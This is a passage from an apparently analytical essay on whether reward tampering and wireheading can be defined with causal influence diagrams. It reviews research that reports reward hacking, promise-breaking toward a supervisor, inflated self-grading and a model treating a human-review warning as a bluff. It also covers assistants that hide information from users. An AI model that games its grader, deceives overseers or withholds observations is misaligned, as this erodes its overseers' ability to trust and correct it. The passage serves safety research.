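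*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) contains a diagram of this kind for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an AI act in the same environment and try to maximise the same rewards. The diagram has decision nodes for both the human and the AI, and a parameter $\Theta^H$ that determines the rewards. Only the human knows this parameter, so the AI has to infer it from what the human does.

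In that diagram, the human and the AI share their utility nodes, so the reward the AI maximises can't differ from the one the human wants. To represent Armstrong's cases, we need separate utility nodes. Let $Q$ be 1 if the AI behaves well and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ be 1 if the person presses the button. The AI's reward is $B$, which its action affects both through $Q$ and directly, by trickery. We draw an arrow to the developers' utility from $Q$ in the tester case and from $B$ in the inspector case.

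Suppose the person presses the button 80% of the time when the AI behaves well, and every time it uses a trick instead.

| AI's action | AI's expected reward | Developers' expected utility, tester case | Developers' expected utility, inspector case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave well | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Trick the person | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two cases now have different graphs, so a structural definition can classify them differently. For example, the definition could count an action as tampering if it raises the AI's reward but lowers the developers' utility. By this rule, the trick is tampering in the tester case but not in the inspector case. The same method distinguishes the two readings of $X$ and $Y$, since we would draw an arrow to the designer's utility from whichever node represents the diamonds.

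This is an improvement because a utility node that belongs to another agent is a different type of node from a chance node, and a structural definition may use node types. Everitt and colleagues already include the intended reward function $\Theta^R_*$ in their model, but only as a chance node, so we can't recognise it without its name. The reply also makes intention less mysterious, since whether the developers want the inspector to leave is a matter of fact, and people who disagree about it can look for evidence. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* notes that researchers have used related causal models to define honesty, deception and manipulation by AI systems.

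But making this reply also means conceding Armstrong's main point, that tampering is relative to what we want. The new diagram separates his cases only because we have added what the developers want, and we have to know which case we are in to draw the arrow into their utility node. The definition may be structural in the larger model, but we can't build that model without knowing what the developers intend.

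Just adding more people or AI systems doesn't have the same effect. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider a helper that advises a human rater, for example by pointing out errors in an AI's summary. The rater's preferences still lie on a path from the AI's behaviour to the feedback, so the graph still permits an incentive to manipulate them. The AI could also use that path to persuade the rater honestly. The helper may make manipulation harder, but adding it to the graph doesn't show which of these influences the designer would accept.

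Once the diagram includes several people's goals, we also have to know whose goals count. Suppose one person wants the AI to behave well and another wants the button pressed. This could be the tester case, where the developers want good behaviour and a sales manager wants the AI to pass however it behaves, or the inspector case, where the inspector wants good behaviour and the developers want the button pressed. The same diagram fits both cases, so the relabelling argument applies again, this time to people instead of nodes.

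If we identify the designer by causal role, as the person whose decision sets the AI's reward function, we will sometimes pick the wrong person. This definition would separate the two stories if we added the developers' decision to the diagram. But when a contractor writes the reward program for a client, the client's wishes are the ones that matter. And when a hacker installs a new reward function, we wouldn't want to treat the hacker's goals as the intended ones.

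Even if we know who the designer is, their utility does not separate tampering from other kinds of reward hacking. The racing boat that circled through the same blocks raised its reward while lowering its designers' utility, so our rule would count it as tampering, although it only exploited a flaw in its reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a flawed reward from exploiting bugs or missing constraints in the environment, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the constraints together specify the task. The designers' utility can show that the agent didn't do what they wanted, but not whether the flaw was in the reward or the environment.

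The rule also misses some tampering. In the grid game with fake observations, an agent that delivers its diamond and then tapes a fake one over an empty tile has tampered, but a designer who cares only about real diamonds loses nothing. To classify this as tampering using the two-agent diagram, we would have to include both the designer's wish for diamonds and their expectation that the lens stays clear.

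## Which labels in the diagram can experiments supply?

In every diagram so far, the modeller has decided which nodes are decisions, which are utilities and which are neither. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how experiments could supply these labels instead. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would be the same if the pipe were wider.

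### A mouse on ice

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

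A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. Its probability of getting the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. The table shows how the best choice changes when we change the ice or the cheese.

| $p$ | $q$ | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
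|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

In the ordinary diagram, $D \to X \to U$, the mouse's decision affects its position, which affects its utility. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism node for each variable, written with a tilde. $\widetilde{X}$ represents the slipperiness $p$, $\widetilde{U}$ the cheese probability $q$, and $\widetilde{D}$ the mouse's decision rule. Changing $p$ or $q$ can change the decision rule, so arrows run from $\widetilde{X}$ and $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$.

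We can detect these arrows only if the mouse can learn about the change. Altering the ice for thousands of trials lets the mouse adapt, so it is an intervention on the mechanism $\widetilde{X}$. If we put the mouse in the left-hand square once, we intervene on $X$ itself and don't change the mouse's decision rule. To measure that rule, we watch many trials after the mouse has finished learning.

### From experiments to labels

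The first of two algorithms finds the arrows. For each pair of nodes, including mechanism nodes, we vary one node, hold every node outside the pair fixed, and check whether the other node changes.

We then work out which arrows between mechanisms are terminal. A terminal arrow comes from something the agent values for its own sake, not just as a means to something else. An arrow from $\widetilde{V}_1$ to $\widetilde{V}_2$ is terminal if it passes two tests:

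1. $\widetilde{V}_2$ still responds to $\widetilde{V}_1$ after we stop $V_1$ from affecting its children, the nodes that its arrows lead to.
2. $\widetilde{V}_2$ no longer responds to $\widetilde{V}_1$ after we stop $V_2$ from affecting its own children.

The arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$ passes both tests. $U$ has no children, so the first test has nothing to cut. For the second, we make the mouse's position random regardless of what the mouse chooses, which leaves it no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The arrow from $\widetilde{X}$ fails the first test. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice.

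The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the nodes. A node is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of its mechanism. All other nodes are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the algorithm correctly labels $D$ as the mouse's decision, $U$ as its utility and $X$ as a chance node.

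Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Causal paths connect each agent's decisions and utilities into one group, and the groups of different agents do not overlap.
2. Agents respond optimally to every change in a mechanism, in every situation they could face.
3. An agent with several equally good decision rules chooses among them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
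4. Terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
5. For each node, the experimenter can install any rule by which it depends on its parents.

The proof shows why these assumptions are needed. Take a decision with a path to its agent's utility. By assumption 5, we can make each node on the path copy the one before, so that utility equals the decision. By assumption 2, the agent then chooses 1. If we reverse the rule for the utility node, the agent switches to 0, which reveals an arrow. If we cut the decision off from its children, every decision rule gives the agent the same utility, and assumption 3 ensures that the agent doesn't switch between them. The arrow is therefore terminal. A node that isn't a utility can't produce a terminal arrow, because once we cut that node off from its children, changing its mechanism doesn't affect the agent's utility.

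### Two diagrams that hide an incentive

These experiments can also reveal incentives that an ordinary diagram doesn't show. One example is the earlier recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Everitt and colleagues drew a diagram in which the prediction depends on the posts and on a model of the user's original opinions. No path runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the utility, so they concluded that the recommender had no incentive to change those opinions.

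Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose users click on 50% of calm posts. Inflammatory posts make users angry, and angry users click on 80% of them, but users who stayed calm would click on only 30%.

If the prediction model learns from past clicks, it predicts an 80% click rate for inflammatory posts, and the recommender shows those. If people stopped getting angry and we retrained the model, it would predict 30%, and the recommender would switch to calm posts. The recommender's policy therefore responds to how posts change opinions, along the path $\widetilde{H}_2 \to \widetilde{U} \to \widetilde{D}$, where $H_2$ is the user's later opinions. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user.

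Suppose instead that the predictions come from a procedure that works out how users would click if they kept their original opinions. It predicts 30% for inflammatory posts whether or not they make people angry, so the recommender always shows calm posts. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases, and only the mechanism nodes show the difference.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust graphical incentive analysis only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision nodes. The recommender that learns from past clicks fails this condition because an arrow leads into $\widetilde{U}$. Reward models trained on human ratings can also fail it. If confident answers impressed the people who gave the ratings, the reward model will score confident answers higher, even when no person reads the answer being scored. The diagram may show no path from the AI's answer through a person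 to the reward, although the AI still gets more reward for answers that would sway people.

The other case is actor-critic learning, in which one part of a system, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, uses these estimates to pick an action. Let $Q$ be the list of estimates. The actor's action $A$ affects the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. Kenton and colleagues model the actor and the critic as two agents. The actor's utility is the estimate for the action it picks, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $-(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when the estimate equals the reward.

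The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because one could reasonably model only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's decision to its utility. The incentive test then implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, which is wrong in any practical sense.

Suppose the actor can deliver a diamond for a reward of 1 or rewrite the reward program for a reward of 10. After training, the critic's estimates are 1 and 10, and the actor rewrites the program. If we lock the reward computer and let the critic learn again, its estimate for rewriting falls to 0 and the actor delivers the diamond. But if we lock the computer and hold the critic's estimates fixed, the actor keeps trying to rewrite the program. So the actor responds to changes in the world only through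 the critic, along the path $\widetilde{S} \to \widetilde{Q} \to \widetilde{A}$.

The two algorithms correctly identify both agents, but the instrumental control incentive is defined for a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a multi-agent version would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. We can avoid the problem by leaving out the critic. In the resulting diagram, $A \to S \to R$, a single agent chooses $A$ to maximise $R$, and the test finds incentives on both the state and the reward.

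### Testing the diamond robot

We can apply the algorithms to the diamond robot if we assume that it learns about every change and responds optimally. It turns from the program to the photograph if we lock the computer, and to the diamond if we also keep the lens clear. If we then rearranged the room so that a different action delivered the diamond, it would take that action. Its policy therefore responds to the mechanisms of the program, the photograph and the diamonds. These responses all stop if we fix the reward at a constant, so none of the three produces a terminal arrow.

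The algorithms label the robot's action as a decision and the observed reward as its utility. These labels are useful because the incentive test depends on them and a modeller could get them wrong. But the diamonds, the photograph and the program are all chance nodes, so the labels do not show which of them the designer wanted the robot to influence.

Adding a node for the intended reward function doesn't help if we only observe the robot. If the designer starts wanting rubies instead of diamonds and tells nobody, the robot behaves as before. If the designer also updates the reward program, the robot may change its policy, but it is responding to the program. In the grid game where the user corrects the reward function, the agent does respond to the user's values. The algorithms would still label those values as a chance node, because they matter to the agent only through their effect on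 its reward.

Even the labels we can test depend on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a blueprint, the thermometer someone builds from it, and whether its reading is correct. If we include all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility.

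Similarly, if the robot's diagram left out the reward, the picture and the program would become utilities. An experimenter who tested the robot only with a locked computer and a clear lens, and recorded only its actions and the diamonds, would conclude that it wanted diamonds for their own sake.

A real robot may also not have learned that it can rewrite the program. If it never tried this during training, locking the computer won't change its policy, so the experiment will show no arrow from the program's mechanism. The robot might still start to tamper if it later learned what the program does.

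### Testing the designer

The designer is also an agent, so experiments on the designer might reveal what they intended. Kenton and colleagues come close to this idea when they discuss thermostats. If we change a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will behave as before, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently. So the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

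They treat trained AI systems similarly. A neural network with fixed weights usually won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, but training it with those new effects would have produced a different network. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward and colleagues use retraining to define the arrows between mechanisms. An arrow runs from one mechanism to another if changing the first and retraining the system, with all other mechanisms held fixed, would change the second. For example, if people gave different feedback, training would produce different weights and activations, but how these internals produce behaviour would stay the same. In a diagram with separate nodes for the network's internals and its behaviour, the decision is therefore the internals, not the behaviour.

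We can therefore draw the agent's boundary in more than one place. The diamond robot and its training process adapt to changes in how the reward is computed. If we also include the designer, the system adapts to changes in how rewards lead to diamonds. A designer who knew that the robot would tape a photograph to the lens would have protected the lens or chosen a different reward. The robot and its training process aim at reward, while the larger system aims at diamonds, and tampering is one way to achieve the first aim without the second.

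This kind of test could distinguish Armstrong's two cases, in which an AI tricks either a tester or an unwelcome inspector into pressing a button. If we told the developers in advance that the AI would use a trick, those who want to test for good behaviour would change the reward, while those who want the inspector to leave would keep it. If we add the developers to the diagram, their responses are evidence about where to put their utility node.

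We could test which range of observations a designer intended. Suppose a designer knows that the robot will deliver its diamond and then tape a fake one over an empty tile. If they would change the design to prevent this, even though the fake doesn't reduce the number of real diamonds they get, they also care about keeping the lens clear. A terminal arrow from the lens's mechanism to the design would show that they care about a clear lens for its own sake.

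These experiments would be very difficult to do properly in practice. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to measure and change every variable and mechanism. We can retrain a simulated robot thousands of times, but we can't have a company design the same product thousands of times under different conditions, with each design team unaware of the others. We could ask the designers what they would have done, but then we would be relying on their stated intentions, which the experiments were meant to replace.

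Designers also don't respond optimally, although the theorem assumes they do. Someone who has never thought about photographs will write the same reward program however easily the robot can reach the lens. If we interpreted this as a considered choice, we would conclude that they didn't mind photographs. If we tell them about the photograph first, we may learn what they want now, which could differ from what they had in mind when they built the robot.

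The algorithms also have trouble when the human designer and the AI share a utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues point out that this case breaks their first assumption, and the second algorithm then assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They hope future work can separate agents with a shared utility.

### Do trained models pursue reward?

Marking the observed reward as the utility node assumes that the agent pursues reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against expecting this of systems trained with deep reinforcement learning. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Turner thinks reward strengthens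 whatever computation led to it, so an agent rewarded for eating pizza might come to want pizza instead of reward.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the set of goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumes that the agent learns one of them. If the diamond robot trained with a locked computer and a clear lens, then getting reward and delivering diamonds are both in the set. A robot that learned to want diamonds has a different diagram, because its utility node is the number of diamonds. The reward program isn't on any path from the robot's action to that node, so the robot has no incentive to tamper with the program.

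A note added in 2023 restricts Turner's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without using a model of the world to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum, reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Planning algorithms are the most obvious candidates, because a program that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the highest will tamper once it predicts that tampering would yield the most reward.

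Language models complicate the argument further because they have usually read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model's thoughts about reward help it score well, training can strengthen them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems mostly found reward hacks by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and deliberately take misaligned actions to get high reward. This is evidence against the view that models never aim at reward, but a model that cheats on a coding test may want to pass the test without caring about the reward for passing.

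In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested what models aim at by changing the models' beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. Their method, like Kenton and colleagues', checks whether behaviour adapts when the consequences of an action change. They trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. They did this instead of changing the real grader and retraining.

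Changing only this belief would not be enough. If a model learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and that another party, such as the users or the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies is

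$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's code has feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, saved at different stages of the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 model its capabilities, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the difference changed comparatively little. The models had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to any preferences described in the documents.

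In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each condition, the documents also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
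| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Averaged over the three other parties, the difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the cheats these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a few tricks.

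This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue what it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering its model Claude Fable 5 away from an internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But most of their own tests used short programming tasks, and the upward trend comes from a single training run. They also had to adjust the documents extensively to get reliable results, so if a new model showed no difference, we wouldn't know whether it ignored the grader or had failed to absorb the documents.

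A model might pursue a grader's approval because it values reward for its own sake, or because approval helps it avoid retraining or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these motives. Kenton and colleagues' test for a terminal arrow could in principle. To run it, we would have to convince the model that approval no longer affects its training or deployment, then check whether it still adapts to what the grader rewards.

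A model may be hard to convince of this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the same o3 training run and found that the model reasoned more and more about how its environment might reward or monitor it. They could not tell from its written reasoning why it took misaligned actions.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test. The model receives an instruction to output one kind of number and a hint that a different kind earns reward. The late checkpoint often followed the hint, but not when the hint was labelled a cost or a loss. It still sometimes followed the hint after a warning that humans would review its reasoning, and in some cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

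In the comments on that post, one reader argued that such blatant cheating suggests a model that wants reward now, because a model with hidden long-term plans would avoid giving itself away. The reply was that such a model might also cheat, since it could reasonably expect that getting caught in a toy test wouldn't lead to serious retraining. The post's assessment of the model is "we can't tell what it is".

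We have to test the diagram's utility label separately for each model and kind of task, since a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs for this reason. Their experiments also don't discover what the developer wants. The researchers could tell when a model sided with the grader against OpenAI's leadership because they had invented the leadership's preferences and written them into the documents.

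## Can tampering be defined without the designer's intention?

The definitions so far require a designer to state which influences on the reward process are acceptable. Researchers have proposed several definitions that don't require this and instead use criteria such as how much an observer learns or the size of the measuring device. Each of these still depends on an assumption that the causal structure doesn't provide.

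### Informative and less informative observations

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines when an AI assistant would keep information from the person it is helping. The model is like cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the human and the assistant share a reward that only the human knows, except that each may see only part of the world.

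The definition uses an idea from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if we could produce the second by adding noise to the first, without knowing the state of the world.

Suppose a clean camera correctly reports whether there is a diamond in the goal area 90% of the time, and a dusty one 70% of the time. If we reverse a random quarter of the clean camera's reports, they are correct with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, just like the dusty camera's. But we can't turn the dusty camera's reports into the clean camera's. A real diamond raises the chance that the clean camera reports one from 10% to 90%, a gap of 80 points. For the dusty camera the gap is 40 points, and processing its reports can't widen it. The clean camera is therefore strictly more informative. Some signals can't be ranked this way, such as one that gives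 only the number of diamonds and one that gives only their colour.

Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a strictly more informative observation. They compare only actions with the same effects because an assistant sometimes has to choose between doing something useful and keeping the human informed.

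We can apply this definition without a list of intended conditions or an intended range of observations. If interference were always harmful, the definition might let us define observation tampering in a way that hardly depends on the designer.

### Assistants that hide things to help

In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and succeeds half the time. Logging is off, but the assistant can turn it on first. The human then chooses whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment earns −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and earns 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

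Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine everything the assistant observes, then some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions.

An assistant that knows more than the human may need to interfere. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, and only some of them are compatible with the rest of the software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can't send messages and can only remove versions from the list. The human then installs a version from the list, and both get a reward of 1 if it works. The assistant's best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. Each removal is an interfering action, because the assistant could have shown the full list without changing anything else. In this game, every optimal pair of policies requires interfering actions.

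This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that extra information never hurts a single decision-maker who uses it well. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by also defining interference for whole policies. An assistant interferes at the policy level if some other rule for choosing its actions would have the same effects and immediate rewards, but a human who knew that rule would learn more. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the shortened list which versions will work, but they can't tell this from the full list.

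Every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies without policy-level interference. To prove this, suppose an optimal assistant does interfere. We can replace its policy with a more informative one and have the human add noise to what they see, so that the human acts exactly as before and no reward is lost. The new policy might also interfere, because there might be a still more informative one. The proof therefore picks the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the world.

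The policy-level definition is broad enough to include behavior that few designers would call tampering. For example, an assistant interferes under this definition if it knows that a door is locked and doesn't try the handle in front of the human, because trying the handle would have shown the human that the door was locked and changed nothing else.

In theory, letting the assistant send messages also removes the need for interfering actions. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

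### Humans who choose naively or make mistakes

The theorem about policies assumes that the human follows their policy in the optimal pair. Real people may not, which gives the assistant two more reasons to interfere.

The first arises when people decide by immediate outcomes. Suppose a human chooses between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built around a graphics chip or an ordinary processor, and a little about the brand of processor. Later, the assistant must choose a computer for them. If both of the human's options have ordinary processors, the assistant learns only which brand the human prefers. It can learn more by making one look as if it were built around a graphics chip.

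In Emmons and colleagues' version, the first choice is worth up to 1 and the second up to 10. If all preferences are equally likely and the assistant shows the computers as they are, the human gets 1 from the first choice and an average of 5 from the assistant's guess at the second, for a total of 6. If the assistant disguises one computer, the human gets their favourite brand only half the time, for an average of 0.5, but the assistant then knows what to choose and the human gets the full 10, for a total of 10.5.

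The human could avoid this by using the first choice as a code, for example by picking the computer on the left if they prefer graphics chips. But the human and the assistant would have to agree on the code in advance, and the human would have to ignore what they want now. If the human doesn't use such a code, the best assistant interferes at both the action level and the policy level, even if it can send messages to the human. The incentive to interfere disappears if the human can also send messages to the assistant.

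The second reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues assume that a human picks an option with utility $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where a higher $\beta$ means a more rational human. The human therefore makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

In their example, a human chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a short summary, which tells the human only which setting is better, or the full manual, which also gives the size of the difference. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

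| What the human reads | Value of the better setting to them | Chance of choosing it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 (the average) | 98.2% | 3.928 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.994 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 |

The assistant scores 3.862 on average by showing the manual, slightly less than by showing the less informative summary, because the human is careless when they learn that little is at stake.

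This effect depends on how rational the human is. With $\beta = 0.1$, the human chooses almost at random, and the manual is better, by 2.60 to 2.39. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information never hurts if $\beta$ is small enough. Hiding the size of the difference helps when $\beta$ is large enough, but the gain shrinks towards zero as the human approaches perfect rationality.

### An experiment with hidden products

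Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees only the first attribute. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and can hide up to four products from the human, who then chooses one of the rest. If the assistant has to hide a given number of products, its best policy is to hide those with the lowest expected second attribute.

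The experiments used 30,000 simulated trials to estimate the average reward in each setting. In one experiment, the assistant knew the second attribute of two products, and the human's rationality parameter $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01, hiding four products was best, since this amounts to choosing for the human. Hiding products lost more reward as the human became more rational.

Another experiment varied how many second attributes the assistant knew. When it knew none, each extra hidden product lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more products it had reason to hide, up to a point.

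We can calculate the extreme cases exactly. In the table, a random human picks any visible product with equal probability, while a careful human always picks the visible product with the highest first attribute.

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant knows 2 | Careful human, assistant knows 2 | Careful human, assistant knows 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
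| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Even a careful human benefits when the assistant hides a product or two that are probably bad. Hiding four wastes what the human knows.

### Interference and tampering

We therefore can't define tampering as interference, because interference includes conduct that any designer would welcome. Suppose a second assistant earns a commission on one version of CUDA and removes all the others from the list. If that version is the only compatible one, both assistants show the human the same list, and both have interfered. To object to the second assistant's policy but not the first's, we have to know what the human wants. Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is bad, and suggest that future systems could disclose it and let users override it.

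The definition also misses some observation tampering. Suppose the diamond robot tapes a fake diamond over a tile that is always empty, so the picture always shows one diamond too many. Anyone who knows about the fake can subtract it, so the picture is as informative as before and the definition does not count this as interference. But the reward program doesn't subtract it, and the fake is outside the intended range on Everitt and colleagues' account.

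A photograph that stays on the lens can affect later pictures only if the model includes it in the state of the world. But then taping it up and leaving the lens clear lead to different states, so the two actions aren't equivalent and the taping doesn't count as interference. To fix this, we would have to say that the photograph belongs to the observation process and not to the world the task is about. The modeller makes the same decision when choosing what to include in $\Theta^O_t$.

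*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* also assumes this division. It defines task-focused actions as those that affect observations only by changing the state. An agent wireheads when it uses any other action to exploit the way observations arise. Suppose one such action always gives the maximum reward of 1, and task-focused actions give at most 0.8 per step. Whenever the agent takes a task-focused action, it receives at least 0.2 less reward than it would by wireheading. It can't make up the difference later because no step gives more than 1. The optimal policy is therefore to wirehead at every step.

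To test this, the researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to complete tasks and grade their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, the models' grades for their summaries exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade had no effect on the reward, the excess was about 0.55, which suggests the models were overconfident even without an incentive to inflate their grades.

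However, the formal definition doesn't separate honest grades from inflated ones. When the grade is the reward, the model sets its reward directly whether it grades a poor summary 0.2 or 1, so neither action is task-focused. The researchers could identify inflation because they measured quality separately, by how closely each summary matched a reference summary. In choosing that measure, they specified what the reward should reflect.

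### Narrow measurement channels

Armstrong tries a different approach in *Defining AI wireheading*. Under his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing the goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures.

Armstrong imagines an AI that is meant to raise the air pressure. If it sets all the world's barometers to a high reading, it is wireheading. If it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, it is still wireheading, even though the barometers correctly measure the pressure around them. But if it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, Armstrong doesn't think it is clearly wireheading. The AI has failed badly if people wanted pleasant weather, but it has changed the whole atmosphere and not just the measurement.

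The domes also show that the boundary of wireheading is vague. Suppose 100,000 barometers each have a dome covering 10 square metres, so that together the domes cover one of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. If the AI keeps enlarging them, they eventually merge into a single dome around the planet, and raising the pressure inside that dome isn't wireheading. Armstrong accepts that some cases in between must be ambiguous.

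One commenter objected that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the best policy would jump from small domes to one large one. But an AI rewarded for the average pressure within a kilometre of each barometer might well build domes of about that size, and we would then have to decide whether it was wireheading.

The size of the channel can't replace the designer's goal in a definition of tampering. If a factory wants to test how barometers perform under high pressure, an AI that builds a small pressurised dome around each one has done what the factory wanted. The domes, the air, the readings and the size of the domes relative to the atmosphere can all be the same as in the weather example. The two cases differ in whether the goal concerns the atmosphere or the air around the barometers.

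Some measurement channels are also large. Suppose an AI has to make a country happier, and its reward is the average answer to a survey of every adult. If it frightens them all into giving high scores, it has corrupted the measurement, but the channel includes nearly everyone whose happiness it was meant to measure. We could count only the survey forms as the channel, but then we would need a rule for where a channel ends. We would also have to choose whether to measure size by mass, area, cost or something else, because nodes in a causal diagram have no size.

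Armstrong's view of the racing boat that circled through the same blocks also depends on what the designers intended. He doesn't think the boat was wireheading, because hitting targets is much of what there is to do in that game. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent earned a high score by similar circling in a richer game such as SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect how well a player runs a whole city. So how narrow a channel is depends on how much its designers meant it to measure.

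Narrowness is still a useful warning sign. If a goal concerns something as large as the atmosphere and an AI achieves a perfect score by changing a few square metres, we have good reason to investigate.

### Gaming and improvement

People also try to raise their scores without doing what the scores are meant to encourage. Researchers in strategic classification study how people change their behaviour when an algorithm makes decisions about them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this may contribute more. The company has encouraged improvement if contributing makes them better engineers, but it has encouraged gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, because the extra contributions then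 raise applicants' scores without raising their skill.

To state this formally, they choose a target variable $Y$, here the applicant's skill, and a decision rule $f$. The improvement that the rule encourages is

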